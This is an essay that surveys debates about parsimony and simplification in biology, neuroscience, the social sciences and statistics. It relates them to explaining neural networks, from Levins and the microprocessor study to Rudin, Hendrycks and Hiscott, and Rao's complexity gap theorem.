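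*A review of long branch attraction* (2005) recounts that for years many biologists doubted whether the problem affected real data, and then discusses cases in which it did. One is a 1996 claim that the guinea pig is not a rodent. The genetic data had made mice and rats appear too closely related to the distant species used for comparison, and adding evidence from anatomy corrected the error. More elaborate statistical methods can also fail. One analysis of gall wasps gave conflicting trees with a calculated probability of 1.0. Parsimony's bias sometimes helps. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* describes the opposite case, in which the two fast-evolving lineages really are neighbours, and parsimony does better than its main rival because it tends to group them together anyway.

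The same error could occur in work on neural networks. Suppose training often produces the same function twice in separate places, but a researcher always prefers the explanation in which one shared part drives two attention heads. Running more prompts will then make the wrong explanation look better supported. As with Sober's common causes, which explanation to prefer depends on how often the same thing arises independently.

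### Generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that biologists have to simplify because a model of an ecosystem that included everything would be unusable. It would have too many quantities to measure, and some would each take a lifetime. Its equations would be impossible to solve, and even if someone solved them, the answer would mean nothing to a reader. Levins therefore thought biologists could not maximize generality, realism and precision at once.

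Someone managing one fishery can give up generality and describe that fishery in detail, with exact forecasts. A theorist can give up realism and write exact equations for predators and prey in general, leaving out most of what affects real animals. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models might specify only that one quantity rises with another, not by how much. To guard against conclusions that came only from one model's simplifications, he compared several models with different simplifications and trusted the results they shared. He described this as finding truth at "the intersection of independent lies".

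In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that no logical rule forces modellers to trade the three qualities against one another. For example, adding migration to a model that ignored it may make the model more realistic and applicable to more populations, while it still gives exact numbers. They also objected that agreement between models is no evidence of truth unless there is reason to think at least one of them is close to correct, because several false models can share the same mistake.

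John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg later defended a narrower version of Levins's claim. If populations differ, a model that gives a growth rate to three decimal places will apply to fewer of them than one that gives a range. This trade-off between precision and generality comes from variation among the things being modeled. It also applies to explanations of neural networks. The claim that some attention heads suppress the repeated name may hold for many language models, while the list of 26 heads holds only for GPT-2 small.

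### Testing the methods of neuroscience on a chip

Neuroscientists usually can't check whether a simple account of a brain circuit is right, because nobody knows the true answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the field's standard methods to a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early Apple and Atari computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

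They removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain, and checked whether each game still started. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. The rest, about a tenth, stopped only one or two. The transistors in this last group carry out small general steps, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

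Other methods also gave results that looked like findings. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as the activity of some neurons tracks features of an image, though this was not the transistors' function. When the researchers reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few main patterns, some of the patterns matched real signals, such as the chip's clock. None of the methods revealed the organization an engineer would describe, with registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic.

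Unlike a brain, the chip was designed by engineers and has little redundancy, so the study can't show how badly the same methods do on brains. But it does show that complete access to a system, down to the last transistor, isn't enough to produce a good explanation. The right explanation of the chip was simple, and the analyses missed it because they were designed to find simple statistical patterns in its activity, not simple steps of computation.

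### Simple tasks and simple activity

In many experiments on animals, researchers record hundreds of neurons and find that a handful of patterns, combined in different strengths, account for most of the activity. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) collects examples, including one in which 12 patterns captured a large share of the variation in 993 recorded cells. These results alone don't show that the brain is doing something simple.

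Gao and Ganguli suggest that the simplicity of neural recordings may come from the experiment. When a monkey reaches for targets in different directions, only the direction of the reach and the time since it began vary. Neural activity changes smoothly with both, so it is similar for nearby directions and moments. As an invented example, if the activity changes appreciably only every 100 milliseconds and every 90 degrees, a reach lasting 800 milliseconds can produce only about 8 × 4 = 32 distinct patterns, however many neurons are involved. Gao and Ganguli call the exact version of this quantity *neuronal task complexity*. They proved that the number of patterns needed to describe the data can't exceed it, and found that it accounted for the simplicity of recordings from monkeys that reached in eight directions.

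If this theory is right, recording more neurons during the same task won't reveal anything richer, and researchers need harder tasks instead. Under its assumptions, the number of neurons they must record grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity, so a small sample can show the overall pattern.

Circuit research has the same problem. Wang and colleagues derived the indirect object circuit from a few sentence templates. A network can only show as much variety as its inputs require, so some of the circuit's simplicity may come from the templates. Researchers can test this by adding other kinds of sentences and checking whether the explanation has to grow.

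### Fitting without simple rules

Some neuroscientists doubt that there are simple rules to find. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks learn much as evolution adapts a species, by adjusting an enormous number of parameters to fit an enormous number of examples. If the examples cover the relevant situations densely enough, the network can handle a new situation by *interpolation*, blending its responses to similar cases, without discovering the rule that generated the examples.

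Hasson and his co-authors think psychologists go wrong when they test people with a few tightly controlled stimuli and then look for the simple rule that the brain must be applying. A network fitted to the natural world may behave as though it follows a rule within the range of its experience but fail outside that range. Hasson and his colleagues still claim a kind of parsimony for their account, because a short description of the network's architecture, learning procedure and goal may cover many different abilities, even though the fitted parameters are too complicated to describe simply.

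Such a description explains why a network does well on inputs like its training data. It isn't detailed enough to predict what the network will do with an unusual input, because that depends on the parameters. The claim that networks only interpolate is also empirical, and may be true for some tasks and false for others. A network that has learned a general method will succeed on inputs far from any in its training data.

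The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* applies an idea from the AI researcher Rich Sutton to neuroscience. Sutton observed in 2019 that general methods using more and more computation have repeatedly beaten clever solutions built for one problem. The essay argues that neuroscientists should stop fitting small models to single controlled experiments, since the results seldom carry over to other settings. It recommends pooling recordings from many animals, tasks and species and training very large models on them, but acknowledges disagreement about what insight this approach would bring.

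A large model of the brain could predict its activity well and help people build medical devices. But Gao and Ganguli say that if a detailed simulation were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to call it understanding. Their standard comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a set of equations when they can say something about the solutions without solving them. By that standard, a neuroscientist who replaced a brain with an equally opaque network would still have to work out how the network functions, though it would be easier to experiment on.

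### Chirimuuta on simplification

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta both defends and criticizes simplification in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She argues that scientists have to simplify because a brain is so complex and changeable that people with limited minds and instruments can learn about it only by holding most things constant, ignoring others and describing what is left in terms they can manage. The resulting models can be useful for prediction and treatment.

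Chirimuuta objects when scientists go on to treat a simplified model as a discovery that the brain is simple underneath. A century ago, many physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of reflexes, fixed responses to a stimulus. Charles Sherrington, whose experiments did most to establish the idea, wrote in 1906 that the simple reflex was probably "a purely abstract conception", because every part of the nervous system is connected to the rest, but others were less careful. Chirimuuta thinks that comparing brains with computers invites the same mistake, since the way experimenters set up an experiment creates much of the regularity they find.

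Her argument applies only partly to neural networks. A network is a computer program, so it literally computes. But a researcher who says that a network "finds the repeated name" has still chosen the sentences, the contrast and the replacement for the ablated heads, and those choices helped to make the description simple. Unlike a physiologist in 1906, the researcher can vary all of them and see how much of the description still holds.

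### The order that biologists did find

A defender of parsimony can point out that biology has often turned out more orderly than people had reason to expect. The genetic code is an example, even though the comma-free version was wrong. Nearly all organisms use the same table, in which similar triplets tend to specify amino acids with similar chemistry, so a misreading often does little harm. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst estimated in 1998 that only about one random code in a million would limit such damage better.

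Crick's idea of a comma-free code was partly right. *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* discusses a finding by Shalev Itzkovitz and Uri Alon, who compared the real code with alternatives that protect equally well against misreading. When a cell slips out of step while reading, the real code leads it to a stop signal much sooner than most of the alternatives would. It takes longer than the comma-free code, which would have stopped the cell at once, but it keeps the redundancy that a cell needs.

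*Simplicity in biology* (Alon, 2007) makes the general case for parsimony in biology. Researchers who mapped how the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* switch one another on and off found a few small wiring patterns much more often than chance would allow. One of them, in which a gene controls a second gene both directly and through a third, appeared about 40 times, compared with about 7 in randomly rewired networks. Many of its copies respond to a lasting signal and ignore a brief one. A biologist who knows what this pattern does can say something useful about dozens of parts of the network without studying each from scratch.

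These successes give some reason to look for order in a complicated system, but less reason to guess it in advance. Biologists found the structure of the genetic code after they had the full table, and the wiring patterns after they had mapped hundreds of connections. The code also turned out to be good at tolerating errors, when theorists had assumed it would be economical.

### Where networks resemble organisms

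Researchers often say that language models are grown, not built, and the comparison has some basis. Training and evolution both select for results, whether or not anyone can understand the mechanism, and both make many small changes to what already exists. So it is unsurprising that networks have features engineers usually avoid, such as polysemantic neurons and backup heads. Genes also tend to have several functions, and many organisms survive the loss of a gene because another can perform the same function.

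Most interpretability researchers work like biologists, cataloguing features and circuits by the million. *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends that more of them work like physicists, who can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules, and look for laws that hold across many models. A commenter replied that safety problems are often narrow, and that a quantity averaged over millions of parameters won't show, for example, that one rhyming sentence can make a model ignore its rules. Both may be right about different questions, just as Fisher's bell curve describes traits shaped by many genes while the sickle-cell mutation explains a single disease.

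Neural networks differ from living things in several ways that make them easier to study. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Gao and Ganguli estimated that at the past rate of progress it would take more than a century to record even the millions of cells in a circuit that controls complex behaviour. A researcher can read and alter every activation in a neural network, and undo any change. A biologist who removes a gene can't return the same animal to its earlier state and remove a different one.

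Researchers can also inspect a network's history in ways they cannot inspect evolution's. Its developers know what data it learned from and what training rewarded, and they can save copies during training. Many training procedures push unused parameters towards zero, which may remove some of the kind of leftovers that accumulate in organisms, although dropout encourages redundancy.

The study of the microprocessor showed that access alone does not bring understanding. Gao and Ganguli made the same point about artificial networks in 2015, when people could already run virtually any experiment on them but had no satisfying account of how they worked. Access does let researchers test whether a simple explanation is a fact about the task or an accident of one network. Gao and Ganguli describe how biologists used a computer to sample the possible control networks that could run the cell cycle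 of yeast, and found that only 3% were more robust than the one yeast has. Interpretability researchers can take such a sample directly, by training many networks from different random starting points and examining each one. This is practical for small models, but training a leading commercial model dozens of times would cost far too much, so evidence about which mechanisms recur comes mostly from networks much smaller than the ones people use.

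## Parsimony in the social sciences

Economists and sociologists mostly judge a simple theory by its predictions, because they can't rerun a childhood or a recession with one part removed, as researchers can with a neural network. They have long argued about whether predicting well is enough. In recent decades they have also tested simple and complex models against each other on the same data.

### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

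The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for simple theories in a 1953 essay. Critics had objected to economists' assumption that firms maximize profit, because real managers don't consult the curves in textbooks. Friedman answered that no theory has realistic assumptions. In his view, a valuable theory explains a lot with a little, which it can do only by leaving out most of the world. Its assumptions need only be close enough for the purpose, and we can check this by comparing its predictions with what happens.

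Friedman's first example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². A ball dropped from a roof follows it closely, despite air pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, but a feather in the same air does not. The only way to decide whether 15 is close enough to zero is to see where the formula works. Friedman concluded that a theory must include a list of the circumstances in which it works.

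He then compared firms to an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming the player solves the equations of motion. The player doesn't solve them, but wouldn't be an expert without getting nearly the same result. Similarly, firms that stay far from maximum profit tend to go out of business, whatever their managers are thinking.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 1992 with the example of a used car. A sensible buyer who cares only about how the car will drive takes a test drive but also looks under the bonnet, because one drive covers few of the conditions the car will meet. Checking a theory's assumptions is similarly useful because nobody has tested all of its predictions.

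Friedman's standard also requires evidence about internal workings when the question changes. An economist who wants to predict prices may assume that firms will use any means to gain monopoly power, and then check only the prices. A prosecutor who wants to prove that the firms conspired needs letters and memorandums, because the assumption is now close to what is in dispute. The same applies to explanations of neural networks. If an explanation covers only the network's outputs, the network need only behave as if it followed the described steps. But if it also covers what happens when someone disables an attention head, the steps themselves are predictions, and false ones count against the explanation.

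### Healy on unhelpful detail

In *Fuck Nuance* (2015), which a sociology journal published in 2017, Kieran Healy objects to the habit of putting back what a theory has left out. He uses "nuance" to mean adding another dimension or level to a theory without any rule for how it relates to the rest. Someone in a seminar can always ask whether things are more complicated than a theory suggests, and they always are, because making a theory means leaving out detail. Healy compares the habit to adding variables to a regression because the explained variance keeps going up.

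He describes three ways it goes wrong. Some researchers retreat into ever finer description, some extend a conceptual framework until nothing could contradict it, and some treat a feeling for complexity as proof of their sophistication. He wants some discipline, whether from logic, formal modelling or method, to limit what a theorist may add, though he does not want theories to be as simple as possible.

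This gives a test for additions to an explanation of a network. "The neuron layers matter too" is nuance in Healy's sense, because it is compatible with almost any result. "Without the later neuron layers, GPT-2 small can't pick the right name" adds something to the explanation, because an experiment could have contradicted it.

### Hirschman on fixed preferences

Healy gives economics as an example of productive simplification. Gary Becker and others used a very simple model of people, as weighing costs and benefits, to analyse subjects far from any market. Hirschman (1985), in *Against Parsimony*, discussed this extension of economics to subjects such as crime, the family and democracy. He granted that it had produced important insights, but argued that the model was too simple even for consumption and production.

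One of Hirschman's complaints was about preferences. Becker and George Stigler had argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Hirschman pointed out that people also have opinions about their own preferences. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and may eventually stop wanting them. Economists who leave this out tend to recommend a charge on pollution, because it raises the cost of polluting. A law against pollution also raises the cost, but it marks polluting as wrong, which may change what people want to do. In a theory with fixed preferences, a charge and an equally costly legal penalty are the same policy.

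An experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000 shows what the simpler theory can miss. At six Israeli day-care centres, they introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. If the parents' preferences were fixed, the fine should have reduced lateness, or at worst done nothing. Instead, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt bad about being late, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) reviews later experiments on individual behaviour and finds that they broadly support many of Hirschman's complications, including the idea that people change their preferences on reflection.

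Hirschman's additions pass Healy's test because they imply that two policies with the same cost can have different effects, which the simpler theory rules out. Hirschman and Healy agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and their remaining disagreement is about which details are worth adding to a theory.

### Geertz's thick description

Anthropologists use "thin" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the criticism that an explanation is "too thin". Geertz's *Thick Description* (1973) took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In the essay's example, two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description gives only the movement, which would look the same on camera for both boys. A thick description explains what the winking boy is doing and what the wink means under a code he shares with his friend. A third boy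 might make the same movement to make fun of the wink, and might have made it earlier while practising in front of a mirror.

The thickness of a description depends on the meaning it conveys and has little to do with its length. "He winked" is thick in two words, while a thousand pages of eyelid muscle measurements would still be thin. Whether an explanation is *too* thin depends on the question. The muscle measurements are enough for a doctor studying how fast eyelids close, but not for someone who wants to know whether there is a conspiracy. A thick description can also be too thin. One that correctly reports a wink but omits that the winker was only pretending to conspire will mislead anyone who asks whether a conspiracy exists.

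Geertz doubted that anthropologists could find general laws of culture. He wanted them to generalize within cases, as a doctor does when recognizing a set of symptoms as measles. Such a diagnosis isn't a forecast, but he thought it could still fail, because the ideas behind it have to keep making sense of new cases. He admitted that some interpreters fit their interpretations to the evidence afterwards, which he compared to shooting holes in a fence and then painting targets around them. Interpretability researchers face the same temptation when they choose a feature's label after looking at the texts that activate it.

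### When the world is known to be simple

In their 1994 guide to research design, the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba treated parsimony as an assumption that the world is simple. They were following Jeffreys, who gave simpler theories a higher prior probability. They thought this assumption suited physics better than biology and only occasionally suited the social sciences, where researchers would already have to know a good deal about a subject to justify it. They argued instead that a theory should be as complicated as the evidence suggests. On this view, researchers don't need a separate preference for simplicity, because the evidence won't support an overcomplicated theory.

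They were stricter about changing a theory to fit data that contradict it. Suppose someone predicts that democracies don't fight each other and then finds two that did. If those two lacked advanced welfare states, restricting the claim to democracies that have them would make the theory fit but give no new reason to believe it. King and his co-authors allow researchers to widen a theory after seeing the data, since that exposes it to more tests, but they require new data before accepting a narrower one. Narrowing a circuit's scope after it fails a test likewise calls for new data.

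*Rival Visions of Parsimony* argues that political scientists confuse the belief that the world is simple with two other kinds of parsimony, a taste for elegant theories and the practice of leaving things out to reveal a recurring pattern and make testable claims. The paper defends only the last, which it describes as a concession to the world's complexity.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers on the Fragile Families study followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, and interviewed their families when the children were born and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams received data on 4,242 of these families up to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each. The teams also received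 the age-fifteen outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. The benchmark was a regression with four predictors: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

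The organizers scored predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 on grades and material hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. Thousands of extra variables and much more flexible methods had improved predictions only slightly over the benchmark. The size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's method.

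*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, partly because the events differ in frequency. In the training data, 21% of caregivers had been laid off, 23% had taken training and 6% of families had been evicted. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would be right 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

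Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study at length to find out why the predictions were so poor. They think the reasons may apply well beyond this study. One limit on prediction is that a survey at age nine can't record later events that change a child's grades, such as a bereavement or a helpful teacher at thirteen.

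### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain why a simple model can match or beat a complex one by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is the average error that comes from the model being systematically wrong. *Variance* is the error from fitting the model to one particular sample, since another sample would have given different estimates. *Noise* is the variation that no model using the same information could predict.

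Suppose the average school grade is 2.9 in one neighbourhood and 3.1 in another, and individual children's grades vary around their neighbourhood's average with a standard deviation of 0.8. A researcher samples the same number of children in each neighbourhood to predict the grades of other children there. The simple model uses one average for everybody. This average is off by 0.1 in each neighbourhood, so the squared bias is 0.01, but it is estimated from all the data. The complex model estimates a separate average for each neighbourhood. It has no bias, but each estimate uses only half the data, which doubles the variance of the estimate.

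| Children sampled in each neighbourhood | Bias² + variance, one average | Bias² + variance, two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.010 + 0.040 = 0.050 | 0 + 0.080 = 0.080 |
| 32 | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 | 0 + 0.020 = 0.020 |
| 128 | 0.010 + 0.0025 = 0.0125 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 |

With fewer than 32 children from each neighbourhood, the false model predicts better. Both models also have noise of 0.64, much larger than anything in the table. Akaike's criterion, which penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter, is one way to estimate from a single sample whether an extra parameter improves prediction enough to justify the variance it adds.

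More parameters don't always mean more variance, however. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, illustrate this with curves fitted to noisy points from a cubic equation. A straight line predicts badly and a cubic predicts well. A polynomial of degree 20 fits the noise and predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts well again. This pattern is called *double descent*. A curve with just enough parameters to pass through every point may swing wildly between them. With many more parameters, many curves pass through the points, and the fitting procedure tends to produce a smooth one. This is part of why a neural network can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new inputs. The network is complex as measured by its number of parameters, but the training procedure limits which functions it learns.

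### Equal weights and short rules

Investment offers a clean test of parsimony because the simplest method, equal weighting, puts the same amount of money in each asset and requires no estimates. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and return among 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, usually from five or ten years of monthly data. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal weighting with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of data. None of the 14 was consistently better on new data, whether judged by return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. The researchers calculated that, for assets like American shares, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with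 50.

The result depends on how investors make the estimates. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that short samples had produced implausible forecasts of returns, and that optimized portfolios usually do better when investors use longer histories or just sensible guesses. Their objection supports the explanation by variance, because it implies that optimization does badly when its inputs are mostly noise and better when they are less noisy.

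Simple models can predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years about 65% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues did about as well with a short list of rules, which predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

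Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using up to 137 pieces of information, but its developer replied that the risk score uses only six. Their test therefore shows that a model with two inputs can match a secret formula with six, which is a more modest finding than matching one with 137.

### Simple models and simple processes

A simple model that does as well as a complex one may still be a poor model, and the process it describes may not be simple, though people often infer both. In the neighbourhood example, with eight children from each place, one shared average is a better model than separate averages. It still predicts poorly, as does every alternative, because even knowing both true averages would reduce the error only from 0.69 to 0.64. The model also misdescribes the process that produced the grades, since the neighbourhoods really do differ.

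The contests fit this pattern. About 45% of the Florida defendants were rearrested, so predicting no rearrest for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. A score of 67% still means that one defendant in three was misclassified. The four-predictor model of family life performed about as well as its rivals, but this doesn't show that children's lives depend on only four things. The benchmark was hard to beat because the available variables, in a sample of this size, held little more information that any method could use.

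A simple model can also predict a complicated process well. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that a simple rule predicted flu-related visits to doctors more accurately than Google's elaborate forecasts from search data. The rule assumes that next week's figure will be the same as the latest one. An epidemic involves millions of contacts between people, but it changes slowly enough from week to week for the rule to work. However, the rule can't be used to predict how closing schools would affect the epidemic.

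A model with few variables can even get the direction of a variable's effect wrong. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration that uses the price of LEGO sets and the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children appear more expensive, cheaper or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces.

Much of the error in the Fragile Families Challenge may have been noise that no method could remove. A neural network's output, by contrast, follows exactly from its input and parameters, so an explanation that predicts the network badly must be wrong or incomplete. Researchers therefore can't excuse a weak explanation of a network by pointing out that a longer one did no better, because both may have left out the same thing.

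### Breiman and Rudin on accuracy and readability

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew a different lesson from prediction, arguing that an equation that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature, however easy it is to read. He described two cultures in statistics. He thought about 98% of statisticians assumed a fairly simple equation for how nature produces the data, estimated its parameters and interpreted them. Breiman sided with the small minority who treated the process as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases accurately.

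Friedman and Breiman both judged models mainly by how well they predict, but Friedman used this standard to defend simple theories and Breiman used it to defend complicated ones. Breiman's main example was the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. He gave a single tree top marks for readability, and gave the forest top marks for accuracy but a failing grade for readability. He thought accuracy and simplicity generally conflict in prediction, and that statisticians should choose accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

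Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disputes this trade-off. In a 2019 paper she argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable, and finding it may be worth a lot of computation. In her best-known example, a short list of rules matches the accuracy of COMPAS.

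Rudin also argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be the model itself. ProPublica journalists investigating COMPAS in 2016 fitted a simple formula to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that their formula assumed too simple a relation between age and the score, and that a curved relation might account for the apparent effect of race. A simple formula can match a model's outputs fairly well and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses.

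Rudin's claim is strongest for *tabular* data, in which each column means something to a person, such as age or number of convictions. She reports that neural networks and random forests often do little better than short lists of rules on carefully prepared data of this kind. A model of images or speech has to build its own concepts before it can apply any rule, because a single pixel or moment of sound is not useful by itself, as a column can be. For images, Rudin's group has designed networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples. People can follow the comparison, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

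Text is also difficult for readable models, and it can contain information that a survey misses. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive abilities and education. The predictions matched or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to other generations or countries, and successful prediction doesn't reveal what links the essays to the outcomes.

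Readability isn't guaranteed even for tabular data. Dubova and colleagues cite simple decision trees that have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first, but also a study in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with a single variable and didn't notice. Nobody has found a short list of rules that continues English text as well as a language model does, so people who want to understand a language model have to explain an opaque model after the fact. They can't avoid the kind of error Rudin warns about and have to measure its size.

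## How short an explanation of a network can be

Rudin claims that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, but an explanation that is wrong about one input in a billion may be good enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short explanations of large models will be wrong where accuracy matters most, and that mechanistic interpretability should therefore get less money and attention.

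### The size argument

Their main argument runs as follows:

1. An advanced model's abilities lie in its parameters, which fill terabytes.
2. People want an explanation they can keep in mind, which means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. Anyone who compresses the model that far loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
4. Risks often arise in those rare cases, so the explanation fails where people most need it.

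They add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, or 2 billion kilobytes, but that is only an upper limit on the information needed to reproduce what the model does. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) reports that networks trained to classify photographs don't readily compress below about 100,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 200 kilobytes, about as much as a hundred-page book. Nobody can read the compressed networks either, so size isn't the only obstacle to understanding a network.

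Limiting an explanation to one paragraph is too strict. Doctors and engineers use reference books too long to keep in mind, because they can look up one part at a time. A 300-page manual holds about 600 kilobytes of text, which is still more than 3 million times smaller than the model, so it can cover the model's whole behaviour only if that behaviour is very compressible.

An explanation chosen for its average accuracy will tend to omit rare cases, since each one adds little to the average. But a rare case can have a short explanation. For example, the effect of "@@" on line breaks takes one sentence to describe. It is hard to know which rare cases to look for, so the size argument is strongest against the claim that a short explanation shows a model will never do anything else.

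The argument also works better for broad abilities than for narrow ones. A programmer could turn the one-sentence account of line breaking into a few lines of code that break lines about as well as the model does, but nobody has found such an account of recognizing pedestrians. The code would replace only a tiny part of the model, so it doesn't suggest that the rest is unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding parts of the model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or change a trait such as honesty without tracing each step. This doesn't require a complete explanation, but it doesn't show which rare inputs would change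 the trait.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that simplifying a model always has some cost. Rao treats both the network and the explanation as functions, f and g, that give an output for every input. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The *complexity gap theorem* is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

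Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose that g gives the same output as f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. In a fixed language, the proof works even without the constant.

The theorem does not limit how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a network answers yes or no to inputs of 100 bits, and follows a ten-line rule except on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Listing the exceptions takes about 91,000 bits, so the rule is far simpler than the network. Yet the rule is wrong on fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Conversely, a program that runs the network and reverses every answer is only about one instruction longer than the network, but it is always wrong. The difference in length is therefore a poor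 guide to the number of errors.

The minimum Rao derives for the worst error is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which for a classifier means one wrong label on one input. The theorem also doesn't identify the input. It could be a meaningless string of characters, where an error may never matter, or a phrase that someone has secretly trained the network to respond to, where an error could matter a great deal even if the phrase is rare.

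The theorem also does not show that K(f) is large for any trained network. A network with a terabyte of parameters may compute a function that a short program could also compute. Rao calls a function *α-compressible* if, for every permitted error δ, some explanation no longer than a constant times δ^−α stays within that error. Halving the permitted error doubles this limit on length if α is 1 and multiplies it by eight if α is 3. To find out which values of α fit trained networks, researchers would have to measure how the length of the best explanations grows as the permitted error shrinks.

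The theorem also applies only to explanations that predict an output for every input. An explanation such as "The answer is always a whole number from 0 to 63" can be short and entirely true because it doesn't specify which number the network will give. Someone who follows Mill's razor of silence can keep an explanation short without making it false.

An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to cover inputs close to a particular one. For example, a function might take ten numbers between 0 and 1 and have an output that changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. One general way to describe such a function to within 0.1 is to divide the input space into boxes and list one output for each. Rao's calculation gives 32 divisions along each dimension, or about 10¹⁵ boxes. Within a distance of 0.05 of a chosen input, however, the output can change by at most 0.1, so a single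 number is enough.

The number of boxes is an upper limit on the length of an explanation, and many functions need far less. For example, the average of the ten inputs takes one line to describe. The local explanation is short because it covers only nearby inputs, and inputs further away need another one. "Nearby" is also harder to define for text, where two extra characters such as "@@" can disrupt a line break.

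### Training's bias towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that networks strongly favour simple functions. If training instead usually picked at random from all the functions that fit the data, there would be no hope of a short explanation, because almost all of those functions are complicated.

The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave a small network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

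The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With ordinary settings, the probability that the network computes any particular function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. A function picked at random from all functions would almost certainly be complex.

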